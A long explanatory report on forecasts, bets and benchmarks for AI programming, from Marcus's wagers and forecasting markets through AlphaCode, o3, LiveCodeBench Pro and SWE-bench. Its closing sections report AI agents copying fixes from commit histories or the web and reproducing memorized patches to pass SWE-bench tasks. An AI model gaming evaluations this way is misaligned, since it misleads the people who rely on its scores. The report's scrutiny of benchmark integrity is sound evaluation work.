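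He noted that random guessing yields 25% on MMLU and that the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. The computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, so a training run would cross the $1 billion threshold before 2026 if that continued. He had come to think that about 80% of the problems in MATH needed no sophisticated intuition, and that an Olympiad gold medal might be easier than he had been led to believe. He had wanted the Tesla threshold to be near human performance, but it was lower than he had realized, because most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. Only the prediction about the dishwashing robot still seemed right to him.

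On code, Barnett blamed the weak APPS tests, which some incorrect programs pass. DeepMind's AlphaCode paper had pointed out these false positives, but he had missed this when he made the bet. The bet's rules count such programs as successes, so 80% was an easier target than it looked.

Other parts of the coding clause made it harder to satisfy. The APPS problems had been public since 2021, so a lab that trains on web text would find it difficult to show that its training data included none of them. The clause also required somebody to publish an APPS score, and researchers tend to move on to newer benchmarks. A model could be good enough and still never meet the criterion. At the time of the concessions, models were far below 80%. Even GPT-4 with CodeChain solved less than a quarter of the competition problems. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded because they expected at least two of the seven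 events to happen, and nothing suggests that code was one of the first two.

Barnett thought he had been right all along that a large gap separated good benchmark scores from a transformed economy. Over two years, he wrote, his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition.

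### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus eventually found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* records their bet, made on 30 December 2024, on whether AI would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

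The list kept the movies, the novels and the proofs from 2022, and the coding task with its wording unchanged. They dropped the cook because they wanted to avoid a bet that hinged on robotics. The new tasks were:

- writing biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts
- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
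- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks and still win. Even if AI managed the other seven, including writing bug-free programs, he would still need it to do one of the last three with little or no human involvement. A reader remarked that these three went beyond AGI toward superintelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Because Marcus could be wrong about the programming task and still win, the outcome will reveal very little about code.

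At these odds, Brundage's break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. The post says the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. Both men also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the outcome determines only who picks the charity.

This bet specifies how it will be judged, which the offer to Musk did not. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. The AI need not be a single system, and its makers may tailor it to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The judges are to consider whether a task was feasible with modest resources, even if nobody attempted it before the deadline. The post suggests a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

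Marcus and Brundage made one of the tasks much more precise. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about "arbitrary" proofs, they added a footnote that proposes testing the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. If each paper is an independent trial, even a system that can handle 95% of such papers will pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and one that can handle 99% will pass about 82% of the time. The coding task contains the equally vague word "reliably", but they did not specify how many programs an AI must write or how many may contain a bug, so the judges will have to decide.

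Marcus also forecast for the first year that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of the year's forecasts, graded this correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four. In September 2025, the probability that some AI would solve more than four within the year was still 28% on a related question listed under Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

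In September 2026, with sixteen months left in the bet, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Marcus is one of the bettors and made the remark in passing, and the judges may disagree. He was also counting tasks AI had solved, while the bet covers any task AI could perform within the budget, attempted or not. In the same post, he wrote that he had offered Musk $1 million bets on two later predictions and again got no response.

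### Metaculus and Manifold

The websites Metaculus and Manifold let the public forecast many of the same claims. Metaculus combines the probabilities or dates that people submit into a community forecast. On Manifold, people trade mostly with play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

The oldest of these questions, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), opened on 18 June 2021, eleven days before Copilot. It covers coding problems that an AI solves on its first try and has the same threshold as Barnett and Besiroglu's coding clause. Forecasters can enter dates as late as 2081, but by October 2024 the community's median was 27 April 2027. In February 2025 the median was 18 March 2027, with a quarter of the probability before late June 2025 and another quarter after early February 2030. A month later the median was still in 2027.

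A date like this depends heavily on which problems count. If only a score on a fixed set of old problems can resolve the question, it may stay open long after models start beating people in live contests, because nobody has published that score.

In June 2023, LordNPython (2023) asked the Metaculus question *When will a free and public AI be able to write working*, which concerned programs of 50,000 lines or more. The community forecast, based on 38 people's predictions, was 28 July 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 25 June 2024, so it has no outcome and the predictions will not be scored.

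Metaculus also has a question on Marcus's coding prediction, and most forecasters there expected him to be wrong. The question is whether an AI will be able to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. Listings on the site showed probabilities of 88% and 90% in October 2024, and a listing beside LordNPython's question showed 95% by November 2025.

Metaculus forecasters expected Marcus to lose the larger bet of 2022 as well, but to win his 2024 bet with Brundage. In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was an 83% chance that Marcus would win. The same page listed a 96% chance that more than two of the AI achievements he proposed in 2022 would happen before 2030, enough for Musk to have won the money. The two forecasts are compatible because the Brundage bet ends two years earlier and requires AI to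 do something worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel.

Manifold's traders were more favorable to Marcus, giving a 68% chance in September 2025 that at least half of his AI predictions for 2029 would be accurate. If those are the five from 2022, at least three would have to be right, so AI could manage at most two of the tasks. That contradicts the 96% on Metaculus, since the two events cannot both happen and their probabilities should not add up to more than 100%. The gap is too large to be explained by AI's improvement in the eight months between the readings. The sites have different users, and each question has its own author and resolution criteria.

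### How the wording changes the winner

Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is the most thorough attempt to turn Marcus's sentence into a test a judge could apply. Its creator thought "bug-free" was silly and impossible to test, so an AI will pass if its program of at least 10,000 lines contains no more bugs than a human's version, allowing for how serious the bugs are. The creator could not tell what Marcus meant by gluing libraries together, and decided that an AI may use libraries as much as programmers normally do. The deadline is the end of 2029, because "in 2029" could have meant the start or the end of the year.

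Later clarifications loosened the standard further. The AI may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once, as a hired consultant could. It only needs to handle typical projects, such as a website or a library of data structures, and may fail at specialized ones, such as an efficient optimizing compiler. Its work will be compared with that of the median programmer at a large technology company. The author, not Marcus, will decide whether it meets the standard.

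These are the rules for the long-program questions side by side:

| Question | Length | Standard | Existing libraries | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's offer to Musk | over 10,000 lines | bug-free, reliably | gluing them together doesn't count | never agreed |
| Marcus and Brundage | over 10,000 lines | bug-free, reliably | gluing them together doesn't count | panel of judges |
| Manifold | at least 10,000 lines | no more bugs than a human's version | normal use allowed | the question's author |
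| LordNPython | at least 50,000 lines | "working" (from the title) | not in the title | annulled |

People who predicted exactly the same technology could win or lose depending on where they bet. Suppose that in 2029 an AI regularly builds 12,000-line web applications from customers' written descriptions, using the usual libraries and leaving three minor bugs in each, where a good programmer would have left five. The AI would easily pass on Manifold. It would fail under Marcus's wording, which required bug-free code, and a strict judge might also reject its use of libraries. It would not have counted for LordNPython's question, which required programs more than four times as long.

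Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that the model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines without access to the original code. That is long enough for either 10,000-line rule, but the model had to reproduce the behavior of an existing program, while Marcus's and Manifold's rules both call for code written from a natural-language specification.

The most lenient wording did not get the highest probability, although one would expect it to. Manifold's version stood at 80% in July 2025, while Metaculus' stricter-sounding question stood at 90% nine months earlier and 95% four months later. Forecasters on Metaculus may have assumed that whoever resolved the question would read "bug-free" generously. Manifold's traders also had to tie up their play money until 2030, which can keep a price below the probability they believe is right. These percentages may therefore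 be unreliable measures of how likely AI is to write bug-free programs.

A question's author can also change the rules while people are betting. Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* concerned a sophisticated program of 2,000 lines. On 28 December 2024, the site added two notes summarizing the author's comments. Under one, the AI had to turn a prompt of more than 3,000 words into at least 2,000 lines that compiled and ran, with a usable graphical interface. Under the other, 500 lines were enough. The author also promised to be extremely generous to the AI in close cases. This left traders who had bet against the AI because of the title in a much worse position.

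AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about future milestones, asked when AI would be able to write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. The system would be given "only" a specification of what a sorted list is and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, so it would have to infer the method from the examples. But public code contains countless copies of quicksort, and a model could recognize the task and write the program from memory. The program would be correct, but someone who reads "only" strictly could deny that the model had reached the milestone.

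## 2022 to 2026: programming contests

New programming contests avoid the contamination that can distort scores on older problems, and they let researchers compare models directly with thousands of human entrants. They also test the skeptical claim that a language model can turn instructions into code but can't invent an algorithm the instructions leave out.

### What a contest problem asks

Entrants typically get five to ten problems and about three hours to solve them. *Backspace*, a medium-difficulty problem from Codeforces, involves two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s one letter at a time, but can replace any keystroke with Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. Entrants must write a program that decides whether the person can end up with t.

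The obvious method, trying every combination of key presses, is too slow. A string of 40 letters already has about a trillion combinations, and the program must handle strings of up to 100,000 letters in two seconds. A fast method compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves to the letters before them. If they don't, the person must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also removed the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s.

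If s is "ababa" and t is "bb", the final "a" doesn't match "b", so the program skips two letters, leaving "aba". The final "a" again doesn't match, so it skips two more, leaving "a", and the answer is no. The code takes about 25 lines, but the problem statement gives no hint to work backward.

Entrants send their programs to a server, which runs each one on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. A program that is correct but too slow fails. Wrong submissions and lost time count against the entrant.

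Codeforces rates entrants with a system similar to chess ratings, and also rates the problems. An entrant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. In the standard formula for such ratings, an entrant rated R solves a problem rated D with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

so someone 400 points below a problem's rating has a 1 in 11 chance.

### AlphaCode

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced AlphaCode on 2 February 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes how the researchers trained models with up to 41 billion parameters on code from GitHub and then on contest problems with people's correct and incorrect solutions. The system handled a new problem in four steps:

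1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the researchers put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt.
2. As Chen and colleagues had done with Codex, the system threw out every program that failed the examples in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of them but could leave thousands.
3. A second model made up more inputs. The system ran the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped programs whose outputs were identical. It didn't know the right outputs, but programs that always agree are probably versions of the same solution.
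4. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones behave alike, so a large group is more likely to be right.

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants. All its training data predated the contests. The researchers submitted its programs to Codeforces' judging server but had to simulate the time penalties. On average, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median entrant. Its results in individual contests ranged from the top 21% to the top 74%.

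The researchers also estimated a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. This looks much better than a rank just below the median because, they explained, stronger programmers compete more often, so the people in any given contest are better than the average user.

The problems AlphaCode solved were mostly the easier ones, although one was rated 1800. Copying whole solutions from its training data would not have solved any of the new validation problems. The system therefore did sometimes produce an algorithm that the problem statement had not supplied, which skeptics had doubted, but it needed an enormous number of guesses to do so.

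### The reactions of Mirzayanov, Aaronson and Davis

DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) quotes Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, as saying he had been skeptical of the system because even simple contest problems often require people to invent the algorithm, which he called the most difficult part. He wrote that AlphaCode had exceeded his expectations and performed like "a promising new competitor". He did not predict what later systems would do.

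The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, called the results absolutely astounding. He acknowledged that AlphaCode made a million guesses and solved only about a third of the problems. But compared with the AI of his student days, he wrote, this was like a dog holding conversations in English while people complained about its grammar. He was fairly confident that programming "will look different", a forecast too vague to score.

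Aaronson then added a colleague's less encouraging point that the number of programs AlphaCode needed to generate might grow exponentially with their length. If so, this method could only produce programs up to a certain size.

In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), Ernest Davis, who had helped Marcus draw up the tasks behind Marcus's bets, called the system astonishing but compared it to monkeys typing *Hamlet*. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with solutions of about 20 lines. Davis wrote that a 200-line program might well require 10^60 samples. That figure follows if every 20 lines multiply the number of samples by a million, since (10^6)^10 is 10^60. He noted that nobody could be sure of the exponential growth without testing it.

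Davis also pointed out that AlphaCode needed the example inputs and outputs to discard bad programs, while people could usually manage without them. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without the examples.

Of the three, only Davis made a forecast precise enough to check, and it was about AlphaCode's method. DeepMind's measurements partly supported his worry about sampling. With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it chose from 1,000 samples, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added less than six percentage points. But DeepMind's researchers also found that better models needed far fewer samples to reach the same score.

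### GPT-4 and AlphaCode 2

A year after AlphaCode, the best general-purpose model was still very bad at programming contests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. In the report's tests on LeetCode, a site where people practice for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams it was tested on, but the model's Codeforces rating was still good evidence for the skeptics in March 2023. That month, Horace He found that GPT-4 solved old Codeforces problems but not recent ones. GPT-4 could clearly program, since it wrote correct functions for 67% of the HumanEval problems, but it could rarely work out what to program when a problem required an idea.

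Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) described a successor to AlphaCode built on the company's Gemini Pro model. It used largely the same procedure, generating up to a million samples per problem and submitting at most ten. The main addition was a model that estimated how likely each program was to be correct and picked the best one from each of the ten largest groups. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent contests, compared with 25% for the original. The researchers estimated that it did better than 85% of entrants.

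AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. If a 20-line program takes 100 samples instead of a million, Davis's arithmetic gives 100^10, or 10^20, samples for a 200-line program. That is still impractical, but it is smaller than his figure by a factor of 10^40, after less than two years and with roughly the same method. Davis may have been right that the number of samples grows exponentially with program length, but his figure was a poor guide to what later systems could do, because a better model lowers the rate of growth.

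His point about the examples held up better. Google DeepMind conceded that AlphaCode 2 relied heavily on filtering out bad programs, required a lot of trial and error, and was too expensive to run at scale.

### Hand-built strategies and general training

People designed the filtering and grouping in both AlphaCode systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) compares that approach with training a model to find its own strategy. Its models, o1 and o3, work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They can also run code, see what goes wrong and fix it, so one attempt may include several rounds of testing.

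The researchers simulated Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, got a rating of 808. An early version of o1 reached 1258, and the full version reached 1673.

OpenAI then built a specialized system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for secondary school students. More training on coding problems raised the rating to 1807, and discarding programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092. The full strategy, which also grouped and ranked programs much as AlphaCode did, reached 2214. The hand-built parts added about 400 points, three times as much as the extra training.

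At the IOI itself, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It split each of the six problems into the subtasks that the IOI scores separately and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It scored 213 of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the system scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It had therefore written good enough programs for a gold medal, but its selection method did not find them within the 50-submission limit.

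OpenAI's o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without being given a strategy designed for contests. On the 2024 IOI problems, it scored 395.64 points within the limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI ran that test after the contest, using a version of o3 whose training data ended before it.

OpenAI found that o3 had developed a way to check its own work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two on small inputs. This weakens both of Davis's objections, because a model that can produce its own test cases and repair its mistakes doesn't have to get every line right in one guess and depends less on the examples in the problem statement.

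The comparison shows that o3 did not need a hand-built strategy, but it does not show how much one would have helped, because OpenAI used much more computing power to train o3 than o1. For each IOI problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs from o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

These are the ratings that the companies reported:

| System | Published | Codeforces rating | Reported standing |
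|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | 1238 | above 72% of recently active users |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | below the 5th percentile |
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | not given | 85th percentile of entrants |
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 808 | 11th percentile |
| o1 | February 2025 | 1673 | 89th percentile |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | February 2025 | 2214 | 98th percentile |
| o3, early version | February 2025 | 2724 | 99.8th percentile |

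The dates are when the reports were published, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4o and o1 in 2024. The percentiles are not comparable between companies. OpenAI placed a rating of 1258 at the 62nd percentile, which is lower than the percentile DeepMind had given a rating of 1238, so the two must have compared their models with different groups of people. The companies calculated these ratings themselves from simulated contests.

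### Medals at the olympiad and the collegiate finals

In June 2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* compared publicly available models with the medal thresholds of past IOIs and past world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for teams of university students. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini both reached medal level. The best results were a silver at the IOI and a gold at the ICPC finals. Gemini reached the bronze threshold in five years of the IOI and silver in one. Because the contests were old, contamination may have raised the scores.

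A new contest avoids that problem. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had performed at gold-medal level in that year's ICPC finals. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then improved their solutions using the results of all the attempts. AlphaCode also made many attempts at each problem, but it could not use the results of one attempt to improve another.

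Outsiders can verify some of these results much more easily than others. AlphaCode's programs went through Codeforces' judging server with the site's permission, and Codeforces' founder publicly vouched for their level. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under contest rules, and it finished in the middle of the field. OpenAI itself measured o3's higher score on the same problems, and the description of Gemini's methods comes from Google.

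The claim that models can't invent algorithms well enough to compete was false by 2022 if competing means keeping up with the typical entrant, as AlphaCode did. By the stricter standard of being among the best, it was true until about 2025, and skeptics could still point to the hardest problems.

### Zero on the hard problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included several medalists from programming olympiads, made the best case for the skeptics in these years. The group collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, capturing each one during the contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online. They called problems rated up to 2000 easy, those up to 3000 medium and those above 3000 hard. More than 99.9% of entrants fail to solve a hard problem, and sometimes even the strongest entrants fail.

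Every model tested scored zero on the hard problems. The best model, o4-mini on its high setting, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones with one attempt at each. Its rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

A rating of 2116 already implies a score of zero, so the zero is not additional evidence of a hard limit. By the formula above, an entrant with that rating has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Nearly all human contestants would also score zero.

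The researchers had also withheld tools from the models. They noted reports that o4-mini was rated above 2700 when it could use a terminal and a search engine, and took the difference as a sign that the high ratings came more from tools than from superior reasoning. This is only partly fair, because human contestants also run and debug their programs before submitting them, although they can't look up solutions online.

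Zheng and colleagues had experts label every problem by the kind of thinking it requires. Models did well on problems that called for known techniques or patient derivation, but badly on those that depended on a single insight. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on games and other problems that required such an insight.

One example is a game in which two players take turns painting over pairs of red and blue cells in a row. To predict the winner for a row of up to 500,000 cells, a contestant can calculate the outcomes for short rows and notice that, past a certain length, they repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes about twenty lines. Mirzayanov had said that the difficult part was inventing the algorithm, and models were still weakest at this in mid-2025.

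The medalists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made more conceptual errors than the people, but was relatively good at turning an idea into working code. It often submitted programs that failed even on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which running the program would have revealed.

The score of zero on hard problems stood for about half a year. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 hard problems (33%), according to Aigazine, which took the figure from a chart by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's panel of experts had not expected this level until 2030. If the 15 problems were a random sample of hard problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, but even one solved problem is enough to show that the hard tier was not out of reach.

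LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists an overall rating of 2887 for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The site collects results from elsewhere and describes the benchmark as including LeetCode problems, which Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out, so the rating may be unreliable. If it is right, the formula implies that the model would still usually fail on the hardest contest problems, with about a 34% chance of solving one rated 3000 and less than a 9% chance of solving one rated 3300.

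The original LiveCodeBench, an older and easier collection, no longer separates the best models. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, at 90.52%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

### Contest skill and building software

Contest entrants don't have to specify what a program should do, which was the difficulty Yellin raised. In 2022, a professional programmer told Aaronson that the hardest part of his job was finding out what the customer wanted. Aaronson agreed that this was a huge part of practical software development and likely to be harder for AI.

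In a 2025 paper, OpenAI also tested its models on HackerRank Astra, 65 tasks modeled on software projects, with several files and common web frameworks. The results allow a rough comparison between contests and more ordinary work. From GPT-4o to the early version of o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 450 points and the share of Astra tasks solved on the first attempt rose by about 10 percentage points. From the early to the full version of o1, the rating rose by another 415 points, but the Astra score rose by only 3 percentage points. Better reasoning helped with both, but a large gain in contest rating could come with only a small gain on project work.

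The full version of o1 solved 64% of the Astra tasks, and on average its programs passed 76% of the tests. Some of the failed programs must therefore have passed some tests, which earns no credit in a contest but may give a programmer a useful start. Astra provides no public test cases, so o1 solved these tasks without the examples that Davis had considered indispensable to AlphaCode.

Failure at contests is also weak evidence about how well a model can write software. In mid-2025, models were bad at spotting unexpected patterns, which contests at the highest level reward, but good at correctly writing the long, standard pieces of code that make up much of a typical business application. A model that scored zero on the hard problems could therefore still have been a useful programmer. Even a model that won a medal might never have had to change a program that someone else wrote.

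## 2023 to 2026: fixing real issues in software repositories

A programmer on an existing project has to find the right place in code that other people wrote and change it without breaking whatever depends on it. How-To Geek complained that Copilot saw only the current file, and Yellin had doubts about real systems, but neither gave a date. Marcus gave one, but his forecast is about new programs. Since the claim that models could complete functions but not work inside a real codebase has no deadline, the fair way to score it is by whether models can do the work now.

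### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, often on GitHub. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. Someone with a fix proposes it in a pull request, and a maintainer, who looks after the project, decides whether to merge it into the code.

In *SWE-bench* (October 2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues used this process to build a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every case where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

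For each task, a model gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The researchers apply the patch and run hidden tests, all of which must pass. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that everything else still works.

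The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The human fix changes 33 lines on average, so finding the lines to change is a large part of the job.

### Why Claude 2 solved 1.96%

Claude 2, a model by the AI company Anthropic, had the best result in the original paper, solving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 0.17%.

The set-up accounts for some of this. The codebases were much too long for the models to read, so a keyword search picked out files that seemed related to the issue. The model then wrote its whole patch in one go, without being able to open another file or run anything. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens of code, it missed every file that needed changing in almost half the tasks. But Claude 2's score fell when the search returned more code, from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens to 1.22% with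 50,000, because models struggled to find the faulty lines among so many others. More than half of Claude 2's patches were also too badly formatted for the software to apply.

But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it still solved only 4.8% of the issues. Hiding most of the irrelevant code in those files raised this to 5.9%. Failure to find the right code therefore explained only a small part of the poor results. In one task from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation, a model found the right function but rewrote it as if a certain setting were always switched on. The change failed the hidden tests, and the model had no way to run tests itself.

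Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models at the time could resolve only the simplest issues, but they made no prediction about later models. They described their method as the most straightforward baseline and encouraged others to try agents.

### How a coding agent fixes one issue

Agents arrived within months. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) lists SWE-agent, which lets a language model use a computer through an interface, among the early attempts. Later scaffolds were simpler, and the one that SWE-bench uses to compare models gives them only a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model writes the next command. The model is still predicting tokens, but the text it works from now includes the results of running its code.

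One of the benchmark's tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames that end in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line. An agent might fix it like this (the steps are an illustration, not the log of a real run):

1. The agent searches the repository for "UsernameValidator" and finds a short file with two validators, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets.
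2. It writes a small script that gives both validators the name "anna" followed by a newline. Both accept it, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
3. It reads the pattern that the first validator uses. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also the position just before a final newline. The agent replaces it with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.
4. It runs the script again. The first validator now rejects the name, but the second still accepts it.
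5. It makes the same change in the second validator, reruns the script and Django's existing tests, and submits the patch.

The human fix is the same two-line change. A model writing its patch in one go could also have got this right if it had the correct file and noticed both validators. An agent that misses the second validator at first can still correct its patch.

### From a third to 97%

Some of the original tasks were impossible, because the issue was too vague or the tests demanded something the issue didn't mention. OpenAI paid for a cleaner set and announced it in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

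Scores on this Verified set rose quickly. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives a rough figure for mid-2024 in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from that time passed the tests on 30 of the 95 Verified tasks METR sampled, or 32%. By early 2025 the best models solved 40 to 52% of the full set. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran the current models itself, and Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first with 76.8%.

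The highest independent result is Claude Opus 5's 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, updated on 1 September 2026. It averaged $1.29 and just under ten minutes per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than a percentage point behind. The gains were largest on the longer tasks. Opus 5 solved 90% of the 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, up from 26% for GPT-5. Vals AI has since retired this benchmark too.

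SWE-bench Verified is a narrow sample of software work, though. People would need less than an hour for 455 of its 500 tasks, and Willison counts 231 from Django alone. A 97% score therefore mostly reflects small repairs to well-kept Python projects.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, withdrawing its support for the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI had selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

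The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original pull request fixed all three.

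The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500 if all the others are sound. That is still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%.

Tests that reject correct fixes make models look worse than they are, so these faults can't explain why scores are high. But they do make Claude Opus 5's score of 97% suspicious. It failed only 15 tasks, and even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty ones, it passed the other 67, which OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Perhaps the reviewers were too strict, or the model used the project's conventions to guess the names that the tests expected. It may also have remembered the original fix.

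OpenAI found good evidence that models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly mention, but the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each, and checked for hints that gave away too much. Each of the three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct patch for the Django username task, including line numbers, when given only the task's number.

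OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can calculate how much memorization raised the scores. Exposure to a task doesn't by itself produce a high score. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, when given the right files, did about as well on issues from 2023 (4.2%) as on older ones (4.9%), which were more likely to be in its training data. But larger models memorize more, so this is only weak evidence that memorization adds little to the scores of 2026 models.

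### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI retracted the recommendation in less than half a year, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by an independent auditor,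 puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

Most of the faults again penalize correct work, but some help the models. The engineers found that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

Some agents also looked up the fixes instead of working them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a competing model, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the fix from the history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

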